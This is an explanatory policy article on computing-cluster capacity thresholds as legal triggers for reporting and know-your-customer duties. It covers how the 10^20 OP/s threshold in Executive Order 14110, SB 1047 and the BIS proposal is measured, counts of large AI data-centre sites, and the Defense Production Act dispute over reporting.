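# Computing-cluster capacity thresholds as triggers for reporting and know-your-customer duties

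## Background: clusters, operations per second and two kinds of trigger

A cluster capacity threshold is a size, set in a law or regulation, above which a computing cluster's owner or operator takes on legal duties, even if nobody has yet trained anything on the cluster. Companies use such clusters to train large AI models. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), set a US threshold of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. While it was in force, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required the operators of large clusters to screen their customers, but the state's governor vetoed it. A capacity threshold returned in November 2026, in US export controls and at a far lower level.

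### What an AI training cluster is

A computing cluster is a group of processors joined by a fast network so they can work on one job. In AI, the processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, or similar chips designed specifically for AI. An operation is one such calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training one of the largest models takes so many operations that a single chip would need thousands of years, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The same clusters can also run trained models for users, which is called inference.

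There is no natural size at which a group of chips becomes a cluster worth counting. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled data on about 500 of the largest systems, used a threshold that changes with the leading system. To qualify, a system had to stand on one contiguous campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth an estimated $7 billion, and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Summit, the leader in 2019, had 27,648 chips and less than a fiftieth of Colossus's performance.

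Clusters have kept growing. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the largest AI data centre in the world is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee. From satellite images, they estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The network matters as much as the chips because the chips train in step. In the simplest arrangement, each group of processors holds its own copy of the model. At each step, it works through a different portion of the training data and calculates how the numbers inside the model should change. The groups must then combine their results so that every copy makes the same change before the next step begins. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper on a cluster for developing language models, names the main operation for this as "Allreduce",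 which combines the contributions of all the processors and returns the result to each of them. A slow link therefore delays every group, and expensive chips sit idle while they wait for data.

Delays in communication between chips grow with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, which often need several buildings. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta wrote its own communication software to handle these delays, which cut the time of each training step for its Llama 4 models by up to 12%. If the same number of chips were spread across 100,000 offices and linked by ordinary internet connections, they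 would be nearly useless for training such models. A legal definition of a cluster therefore has to address location and network speed as well as the number of chips.

### Who owns, runs and uses one

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a supply chain that starts with the design, manufacture and testing of chips. The chips then accumulate in data centres, where AI developers use them. Several parties can stand between the finished chip and the finished model:

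- The chip owner has bought the processors.
- The data centre operator runs the building, with its power, cooling and network connections, and may do so for chips that belong to somebody else.
- The cloud provider rents out computing power over the internet. In the form that matters most for these rules, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers get the use of the machines and decide for themselves what to run on them.
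- The reseller rents computing power from a provider and rents it on to others, a practice that *Compute at Scale* (2023) notes in its survey of the data centre industry.
- The customer holds the account and pays the bill.
- The model developer designs the model and directs its training.

Developers often rent computing power because a large cluster costs so much to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of OpenAI, which then worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic, which worked with Amazon and Google. But one firm may fill nearly all the roles. Google rents out computing power and trains its own models, while Meta builds clusters mainly for its own use. The paper counts such firms as "compute providers" even when they supply only themselves, so that an AI company cannot escape a provider's duties by describing its use as internal.

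A firm that trains its own model on its own cluster can report the cluster to a government, but it has no outside customer to screen. A firm that rents out a cluster can report it and also screen the customer, but if that customer is a reseller, the firm may never deal with the developer.

A cluster's location also does not show who is using it. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The United States had about three quarters of the performance in that dataset in 2025, and China had 15%. Many of these systems are open to remote users, so a developer in one country may be training a model on chips in another.

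### Capacity and training compute

People use "computing power" to mean either capacity or training compute. Capacity is the maximum number of operations a cluster could perform each second, written here as OP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, however long the training took. The two are easy to confuse in the usual notation, because engineers write FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) for capacity and FLOP or FLOPs for training compute.

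A cluster's capacity is like a car's top speed, and the compute used in a training run is like the length of a journey. The car has the same top speed even if it never leaves the garage, and the length of a journey does not show how fast the car could go.

Pilz and colleagues calculate a cluster's capacity by adding up the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed for each chip. In March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips at about 10^15 OP/s each, or 2.0 × 10^20 OP/s in total. This figure is for 16-bit precision, which means that the chips use 16 bits for each number in a calculation. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so the same cluster has a different capacity at each precision. Training has moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones and partly to 8-bit ones, so the choice of precision matters to anyone writing a threshold.

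No real job runs at the theoretical maximum, just as no real journey takes place entirely at top speed. Chips wait for data, for one another, and for repairs. The share of the theoretical capacity that a job achieves is its utilisation, and it connects the two quantities:

training compute = capacity × utilisation × time in seconds

Executive Order 14110 used both kinds of trigger, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters and a general threshold of 10^26 total operations for models. The first is a rate and the second is a total, so they cannot be compared directly, but dividing the total by the rate gives a length of time. At full theoretical speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 29 days. A cluster with a tenth of the capacity could train the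 same model at the same utilisation in about 290 days.

### Cluster triggers and model triggers

A cluster trigger is a rule that applies once a cluster's capacity passes a set level. A model trigger applies once a model's training compute or cost passes a set level. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the central dispute over the California bill as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks.

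A cluster trigger places the duty on whoever has the machine, and the executive order named companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster. The duty under a model trigger falls on the developer, who may own no chips. An owner can work out a cluster's capacity from the chips' specifications before the first job starts, but a developer can only estimate a model's training compute until the training run ends, because the total depends on that particular run.

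A cluster trigger can create two kinds of duty. One is reporting, where the owner tells the government about the cluster. Under the order, owners had to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. These reports give officials something like a register of large machines, but do not by themselves show what anyone is doing on them.

The other duty is customer screening, usually called "know your customer" (KYC). It requires a provider to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before or while serving them. KYC is modeled on banking. Heim and colleagues recount that international standards against money laundering require banks and similar firms to check who their customers are, keep records on them and help stop the movement of criminal money. They add that banks far outnumber the firms that can supply computing power on the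 scale of the most advanced AI. Screening does not always involve routine reporting. A provider may verify a customer and keep the file, handing it to the authorities only when it finds a violation or receives a warrant. Alternatively, the law may require the provider to notify the government whenever a certain kind of customer or job appears.

A duty to screen customers does not have to depend on cluster size. In the executive order, the capacity threshold alone triggered only reporting. Separate provisions required the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers of US cloud companies, including those who came through foreign resellers. SB 1047 would have made cluster capacity a trigger for screening too.

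### From the executive order to the export rule

The main events fall within little more than three years:

- **30 October 2023.** President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with a cluster trigger at 10^20 OP/s and a model trigger at 10^26 operations.
- **29 September 2024.** Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which covered developers of large models and "those providing the computing power" to train them.
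- **20 January 2025.** President Trump revoked the order, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records.
- **19 November 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

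The export rule measures capacity in another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP across all the chips the companies in question can access.

This history raises practical questions first. Which machines count as one cluster, and at what precision should their owner count the operations? What did the executive order require owners to report, and to whom? How much can a cloud provider find out about a customer's work, and what would California have required it to ask? It also raises questions about the choice of trigger. What does a threshold based on hardware cover that one based on models misses, and what does the hardware threshold itself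 miss? Why did legislators who later wrote laws for the most advanced AI leave clusters out? Why did export officials take up capacity again in 2026, at a level so far below 10^20 operations per second?

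## How the 10^20 threshold is measured

The drafters of Executive Order 14110 meant their cluster threshold as a stopgap. The order, which the Federal Register printed in November 2023 as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which clusters owners had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, a default applied. It covered any set of machines that:

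- stood together in a single data centre;
- were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s); and
- had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

Integer operations work on whole numbers. Floating-point operations, which AI training mostly uses, work on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

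Two texts from 2024 adapted this default. California's version is in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, cited here from AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI laws. BIS published its version in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, in a proposed rule to carry out the order.

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in OP/s | "of 10^20" | at least 10^20 | greater than 10^20 |
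| Networking | over 100 Gbit/s | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | a single data centre | no condition | no condition |
| Link to AI | "for training AI" | "can be used for training" AI | "for AI training" |
| Sparsity | not mentioned | not mentioned | excluded |
| Multiply-and-add step | not mentioned | not mentioned | counts as two operations |
| Precision | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

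### Theoretical maximum capacity

The threshold applies to a cluster's theoretical maximum capacity, which an owner can calculate from the chips' published peak speeds. Low utilisation does not bring a cluster below the threshold.

The calculation depends on what counts as one operation. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third in a single step. BIS proposes counting this step as two operations, which it describes as the industry convention. If an owner counted it as one, each chip's calculated speed would halve, and a cluster would need twice as many chips to reach the threshold.

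The words around the number can matter too, since one of the best-known clusters of 2024 came within about 1% of the threshold. Read literally, a capacity "of 10^20" means exactly 10^20, though nobody could sensibly have intended that. A cluster at exactly 10^20 OP/s would fall under SB 1047, which uses "at least", but not under BIS's proposal, which uses "greater than".

### Sparsity

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the chips multiply by the incoming data. Many weights are close to zero and contribute little. If a developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, recent NVIDIA chips can skip the multiplications by zero, which doubles their theoretical speed. Engineers call this sparsity, and they use "dense" for the ordinary calculation, which skips nothing. Developers use sparsity mostly to run finished models and seldom to train new ones.

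NVIDIA advertises the doubled speed. Its datasheet for the H100, the leading AI chip when President Biden signed the order, lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision, with a footnote mark beside the figure (NVIDIA, 2023). The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for its computing cluster, states that figures marked this way assume sparsity and that the values without it are half as large. The dense speed is therefore about 990 teraFLOPS.

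The choice of chip speed changes who has to report. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the threshold at around 50,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Its footnote uses 1,979 trillion operations per second, the chip's speed with sparsity. At the dense speed, which excludes sparsity, the threshold is about 101,000 chips. The order does not rule out the firm's reading, and the phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the larger of the two published speeds. But the capacity also had to be "for training AI", which favours the dense speed because developers train mostly without sparsity. BIS's proposal would have settled the point by adding the words "without sparsity", doubling the number of chips an owner could hold before the duty began, compared with the firm's reading.

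### Precision and the number of chips

None of the three texts specifies a numerical precision. The order defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, so an operation on 64-bit numbers counts the same as one on 8-bit numbers. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics pointed out within days that the government could mean 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and guessed that the White House had 16-bit precision in mind because AI companies usually report performance at that precision.

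In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) varied the precision by chip when converting training-compute thresholds into chip hours and dollars. Clark assumed 8-bit precision for NVIDIA's H100 but 16-bit for the older A100, which does not support 8-bit floating-point numbers. The research group Epoch AI did not choose a single precision for its older database of computing clusters. It recorded both each cluster's 16-bit capacity and its highest capacity at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* specifies speeds without sparsity for the second figure.

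The number of chips at the threshold is 10^20 divided by the speed of one chip. For the H100 at dense 16-bit precision, this is:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

At dense 8-bit precision, each H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold falls to about 50,500. Across all possible readings, the number ranges from about 25,000, using the 8-bit speed with sparsity, to about 1.5 million, using the chip's fastest 64-bit speed.

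The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold also depends on the version of the chip. These figures are for the SXM version, which NVIDIA builds for servers with several closely linked chips. The version on a standard PCIe expansion card is about a quarter slower, so an owner would need about 132,000 of them at dense 16-bit precision.

The same calculation gives very different results for Rubin, which NVIDIA scheduled for release in the second half of 2026. Rubin can also train with 4-bit numbers. The table below uses Rubin's speeds at each precision, as listed by the hardware news site Wccftech, and the H100's dense speeds.

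| Type of number | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s for 10^20 OP/s | Operations per second, one Rubin | Rubins for 10^20 OP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit floating-point | none listed | – | 35 × 10^15 | 2,900 |
| 8-bit integer | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 | 0.25 × 10^15 | 400,000 |

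NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips. Reaching the threshold takes about 350 racks at 16-bit precision, enough to fill a large building, and 40 racks at 4-bit precision. Chip designers keep adding lower-precision formats because developers gain a great deal from them, and each new format reduces the number of chips needed to reach the threshold without any change in the law.

The order also allowed either integer or floating-point operations to be counted, but did not say which to use when their speeds differ. This did not matter on the H100, which runs 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations at the same speed. Rubin runs 8-bit integer operations at one-seventieth the speed of 8-bit floating-point operations. An owner of 10,000 Rubins could say that the cluster performs only 2.5 × 10^18 integer operations per second, and a regulator could answer that it performs 1.75 × 10^20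 floating-point operations per second at the same bit length. The regulator has the better argument, since a maximum should be the highest figure available.

For the new chip, NVIDIA publishes 4-bit speeds of 35 × 10^15 operations per second for training and 50 × 10^15 for inference. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on such hardware, assumes that the inference figure includes sparsity. A threshold for training should use the lower figure.

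TPP, the export-control measure, reduces the precision problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length. A drafter could also have specified "at 16-bit precision, without sparsity" in the definition.

### The first Colossus cluster

xAI's Colossus shows how much depends on these choices. Section 1's figure of 200,000 chips is for March 2025, but the cluster began with half as many. Epoch AI dates its first 100,000 H100s to 2 September 2024, nine days before BIS published its proposal.

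At dense 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s have a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 OP/s, about 1% below the threshold. Another 1,100 chips would have put the cluster over it. At dense 8-bit precision, the same machines have a capacity of 1.98 × 10^20 OP/s, nearly twice the threshold. The lawyers' method, which uses 16-bit precision with sparsity, gives the same figure. Rounding the H100's dense 16-bit speed up to 10^15 OP/s would put the cluster at exactly 10^20 OP/s, which would meet the threshold if the rule said "at least" but not if it said "greater than".

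Morrison Foerster expected the order to encourage some companies to build clusters just below the threshold. NVIDIA had already designed a line of chips to fall just under an export limit. As far as anyone outside xAI can tell, Colossus fell just below the threshold by coincidence, since 100,000 GPUs is a round number for a large purchase and xAI doubled the cluster within six months. The European Union later chose the same minimum, 100,000 H100 equivalents, for each of its planned "AI gigafactories", according to interface, a European policy think tank. The smallest permitted gigafactory would therefore also fall about 1% short of 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision.

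### When machines count as one cluster

The networking condition excludes scattered computers, such as office workstations on ordinary connections, but it is unclear whether the 100 Gbit/s applies to each link, each machine or each chip. Suppose a server holds eight chips, each with its own link of exactly 100 Gbit/s. No single link is "over 100", yet the server can exchange 800 Gbit/s with the rest of the cluster. An owner who wanted to avoid the duty could cite the speed of each link, and a regulator could respond by citing the server's total.

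New hardware has made the ambiguity less important. Hashrate Index, an industry site, lists 1.6 terabits per second of networking for each Rubin chip. That is 16 times the order's minimum and more than five times BIS's.

BIS's minimum of 300 Gbit/s falls between the speeds of two generations of network equipment. A standard link carries 200 Gbit/s in the older generation, HDR, and 400 Gbit/s in the newer one, NDR. In its published comparison of an A100 cluster with a newer H100 cluster, NVIDIA used HDR for the A100 cluster and NDR for the H100 cluster. If the minimum applies to each link, BIS's version would exclude clusters with HDR links, whereas the order and SB 1047 would include them.

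Few A100 clusters would have been exempted as a result, because it takes about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision. The change would have mattered more for newer chips on slower networks. Epoch AI notes that some owners build GPU clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. Exempting those clusters makes sense for a rule about training frontier models, but an owner could also buy 150,000 H100s, connect them with 200 Gbit/s links, and avoid the reporting requirement by accepting slower training.

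"Transitively connected" means that machines count together even if no direct link joins them. If A connects to B and B to C, A and C belong to the same set. The drafters needed the term because machines in a large cluster mostly connect through layers of switches, not directly to each other. Without it, an owner could argue that a hall of 100,000 chips was thousands of small clusters.

The word "transitively" also means that machines that do not work together can count as one cluster. Suppose two halls in one building each have 60,000 H100s and a fast internal network, with a single 400 Gbit/s link between them. The link is far too slow for training one model across all 120,000 chips, but it connects the halls transitively, so the building passes the threshold at dense 16-bit precision. Similarly, a cloud provider may rent the machines in one data centre to hundreds of customers, none of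 whom can use more than a small part of them. The shared network still makes the whole data centre one cluster, which its owner would have had to report under the order.

### One data centre or several

The threshold applied only to machines in a single data centre, a term the order did not define. The owner of a campus with four buildings, each holding 40,000 H100s, could count each building as a data centre and stay below the threshold at 16-bit precision, or count the whole campus as one and exceed it. The phrase "physically co-located" suggests that distance matters, but the order doesn't specify how close the machines must be.

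Developers have begun to train models across sites that are clearly separate. *Data Centers 2026*, Data Center Richness' survey of the largest AI campuses, describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Its examples are Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio, and Omaha, Nebraska. The Omaha group includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa. Epoch AI measures such sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. In January 2026, it listed about 92,000 at one Council Bluffs site and 65,000 at Omaha. Each site had fewer than the 101,000 needed to reach the threshold at 16-bit precision, but together they had about 157,000.

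Under the order's definition, these would be two separate data centres, each below the threshold. SB 1047 and BIS's proposal have no location condition, so the two sites would count as one cluster if fast enough links joined them. This is not certain, because both texts require "data center networking", and an owner could argue that a long-distance fibre line between two cities doesn't qualify.

Location also mattered in a second part of the order, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers. Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted only if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 definition. Read literally, this would have excluded even a very large model if its developer split the training between two data centres that were each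 below the threshold.

### "For training AI"

This condition excludes machines that perform vast numbers of operations for other purposes, such as Bitcoin miners. Their chips carry out integer operations very fast, but they can do only one calculation, which is useless for AI.

General-purpose hardware is harder to classify. Epoch AI's older database includes GPU clusters built for work unrelated to AI, although their chips could also run AI jobs. A national laboratory might have a supercomputer with 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision and use it only for weather and nuclear physics. SB 1047 would cover the supercomputer because it "can be used for training" AI, whatever the laboratory does with it. The order is less clear. "For training AI" could describe the cluster's purpose, which would exclude the laboratory. It could also describe how to measure capacity, as the speed the cluster would reach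 when training AI, in which case the laboratory would have to report.

Clusters for inference raise the same question on a larger scale, since AI companies use many of their chips to answer users' requests. If reporting depended on a cluster's purpose, a company could label a cluster "inference only", report nothing, and start training on it the following week. The capability test in SB 1047 closes this gap, but it also covers clusters that never train anything. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis for the senators considering the bill, repeats the wording in its definition but does not discuss this point there.

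BIS kept the order's phrase, with the words rearranged, but defined training broadly to include fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A cluster used only for fine-tuning would therefore still count as a cluster for AI training.

### How many clusters are above the threshold

At dense 16-bit precision, no operating site in Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centres reached the threshold of 10^20 OP/s while the order was in force. The record begins in August 2024, but probably no cluster in the world had that capacity in 2023. The largest site in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus overtook it in September with 100,000, slightly below the roughly 101,000 needed to reach the threshold. Colossus became the first site in the record to pass that number when it doubled in size on 17 February 2025, four weeks after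 President Trump revoked the order.

That result is consistent with BIS's September 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. BIS did not give separate figures for the two.

The number of sites then rose quickly. The counts below come from Epoch AI's table as it stood in June 2026, with two corrections from its later data.

| Date | Sites above 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits | Sites above 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits |
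|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0 | 5 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 20 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 24 | 34 |

Seven companies own 23 of the 24 sites: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI (the table's current name for xAI's Colossus business). The table lists no owner for the other site, which is in Malaysia. A reporting duty on today's clusters would produce many more reports than in 2024, but still from a small group of firms.

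More sites have passed the threshold since June. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists three that did so at 16-bit precision between 26 October and 5 November 2026: Meta's sites at Los Lunas and Aiken, and Anthropic's at Lake Mariner. Los Lunas had been at about 100,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly Colossus's initial capacity, but with only 39,500 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. By late November the largest site, Colossus 2, had 1,475,000 H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI, or nearly 15 times the threshold.

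These are counts of sites, which are not quite the same as clusters in the legal sense. Epoch AI groups buildings that have a common owner or operator and are usually within 10 km of one another, but it notes that they may not share a network, so some of the 24 sites could be several smaller clusters. The count may also miss sites that nobody has publicised, because Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*.

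Outside estimates can also be badly wrong when nobody knows which chips a building contains. Epoch AI's June table listed Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China at about 130,000 H100 equivalents, which would have put it above the threshold. A copy of the data that Globaïa (2026) published in September lists it at 32,000, based on 213,000 of NVIDIA's much slower H20 chips, so the counts above leave it out. One advantage of a legal reporting duty over satellite images is that owners know which chips their clusters contain.

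Even a tally in "H100 equivalents" depends on the numerical precision used to compare chips. Epoch AI's figures for a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, imply that one Rubin counts as about 8.8 H100s, which is the ratio of their 8-bit speeds. At 16 bits, the ratio is only about four. As more sites use Rubins, tallies based on the 8-bit ratio will overstate how many sites pass the threshold when it is measured at 16 bits.

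A fixed threshold will become less useful for identifying exceptional machines as computing capacity grows. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if past trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 OP/s at 16-bit precision, 200 times the order's threshold. The order allowed the Commerce Secretary to raise the threshold, but BIS's proposal eleven months later kept it at 10^20.

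### Why 10^20

Neither the order nor BIS's proposal explains the choice of 10^20, and no official appears to have explained it in public. For the model threshold, Morrison Foerster cites a report in *Time* that a Biden administration official said the government set the line above existing models but low enough to catch the next generation.

The drafters may have applied the same reasoning to clusters. The dates fit if the threshold counts 16-bit operations, since the first known site passed 10^20 OP/s about sixteen months after the order. The drafters may also have started from the model threshold and picked a cluster that could reach 10^26 operations in a convenient time. At full theoretical speed, a 10^20 OP/s cluster would take a million seconds. Both explanations are guesses, and the round number of seconds is weak evidence for the second, because dividing any power of ten by a smaller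 one gives a round number.

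## How cluster owners had to report under Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order created the reporting duties for both clusters and models. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require the reports. A cluster owner therefore had nothing to file until the Commerce Department asked, although Morrison Foerster described Section 4.2 as placing direct obligations on private companies.

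### What owners had to report

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, so it would have applied to universities and private investors as well as technology companies.

The order did not explain who possesses a cluster when several parties share it. Suppose an investor buys 120,000 H100s, pays a data centre operator to house and run them, and rents them all to one AI developer for two years. The investor has acquired the cluster, the operator houses it, and the developer controls what runs on it. Any of the three might have had to report. Duplicate reports would have done little harm, but each party could have assumed that another had reported.

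Owners had to report a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. For the investor's cluster, the report could consist of an address and a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision. Owners did not have to report who was using the cluster, what the users were training or how they themselves protected the machines.

Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to report far more than cluster owners. The order used this term for broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that are good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws to exploit in cyberattacks.

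| | Cluster report | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, individuals and other organisations | Companies |
| What triggers it | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Developing a model, or showing an intent to |
| Main content | Existence, location and total computing power | Current and planned training |
| Security | Not listed | Physical and cyber protection of the training and the weights |
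| Ownership | Not listed | Who owns and who holds the weights |
| Testing | Not listed | Results of red-team tests, and safety measures taken |

Red-team tests are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it. The order left guidance on these tests to NIST, the federal standards agency. Until NIST issued that guidance, developers had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

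A company that trained large models on its own cluster had to report both the models and the cluster. Its cluster report added the cluster's location and capacity to the much more detailed information in its model reports. Cluster reports mattered more for owners that trained no large models themselves, such as some cloud providers, because the model reports did not cover them.

The Secretary of Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before replacing the order's default thresholds. The order set a lower default threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, but no matching lower threshold for clusters. A cluster with a thousandth of the reportable capacity could perform 10^23 operations in under twelve days at full theoretical speed, so a developer could have had to report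 a biological model even though no one had to report the cluster that trained it.

### The power to survey industry

An executive order can compel private companies only if the president has that power from the Constitution or Congress, as Morrison Foerster explains. President Biden based the reporting duties on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president demand information and reports from any person, including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

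BIS had used this power for decades. Thea Rozman-Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, told a House subcommittee that the department had carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects ranging from semiconductors and satellite imagery to textiles and footwear (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). Failures in military equipment led the department to study counterfeit electronics. Its 2010 assessment found weaknesses in how industry and government bought and tested parts, and eventually led to Senate hearings and changes in the law.

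Companies must answer these surveys under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations in *15 CFR Part 702*, even if they have confidentiality agreements with customers. This affects cloud providers, which often promise customers secrecy. Companies also cannot give an overall total when BIS has asked for specific figures, so a provider could not avoid questions about each cluster by reporting its combined capacity.

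BIS must keep the answers confidential unless its head determines that withholding them would be against the interest of the national defence. Anyone who willfully breaks that rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics objected that Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act for overseeing AI in peacetime. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised this objection with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), he argued that the act was for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the companies involved had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo conceded that "it's not tanks and missiles" but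 said that AI, semiconductors, data centres, satellites and drones are the technology of the modern world.

The foundation, which opposed the reporting duties, considered this answer irrelevant. It argued that the act exists to raise production when defence goods are short, and that there was no shortage and the AI reports would not raise production. A member had asked "What does this have to do with defense production?" at an earlier U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

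The act's history makes it hard to argue that it is only for wartime. Laura Taylor-Kale, then the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, told senators in July 2024 that presidents had used it since 1950 "in war, peace, and during national emergencies" (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026). The survey of footwear makers did not depend on a war either.

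A better objection concerns the act's definition of "national defense", which lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that a term defined in a statute has only the meaning given there. It says the plain meaning of military and energy production suggests activities such as building equipment and making weapons. A commercial data centre does not fit easily under that heading. But a second sentence in the definition adds the protection of critical infrastructure, which the order explicitly invoked.

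BIS gave the government's fullest justification for the reporting requirement in its Federal Register notice of September 2024. It argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that more capable models could improve all of these products. It also argued that American defence manufacturers will need such models because other countries are building them into their defences. BIS concluded that the government has to know how many companies are developing these models, plan to develop them, or "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so, so that it can decide whether to encourage more development. BIS said the government also has to know whether the models are reliable, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and what an enemy could do with them.

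This argument supports the cluster report better than the model report. Counting the machines that could train an advanced model is much like counting the factories that could make artillery shells, and BIS had done that sort of work for decades. Demanding a company's safety test results is closer to regulating a product. Rozman-Kendler's testimony helped the critics. She told the House subcommittee that the survey data would inform safety and security standards and make Americans more comfortable adopting AI, which are not the usual reasons for measuring industrial capacity.

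No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order ended. Some supporters also wanted a firmer legal basis. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. The existing authority was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

### The survey of January 2024

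BIS sent its first demand for information on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. An alert published the same day by the law firm Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), reported that Raimondo had said at a Stanford University event that the government was preparing to use the DPA this way. Three days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful AI systems now had to report on those systems and on any large clusters able to train them. BIS later called this first round a pilot survey.

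In May 2024, Rozman-Kendler described the survey's recipients as "frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) developers and computing cluster providers". In September, BIS described them as companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. If the second description is complete, a company that owned a very large cluster but trained no large models was not surveyed, even though the order covered it. Any survey also misses companies that officials don't know about or choose not to ask.

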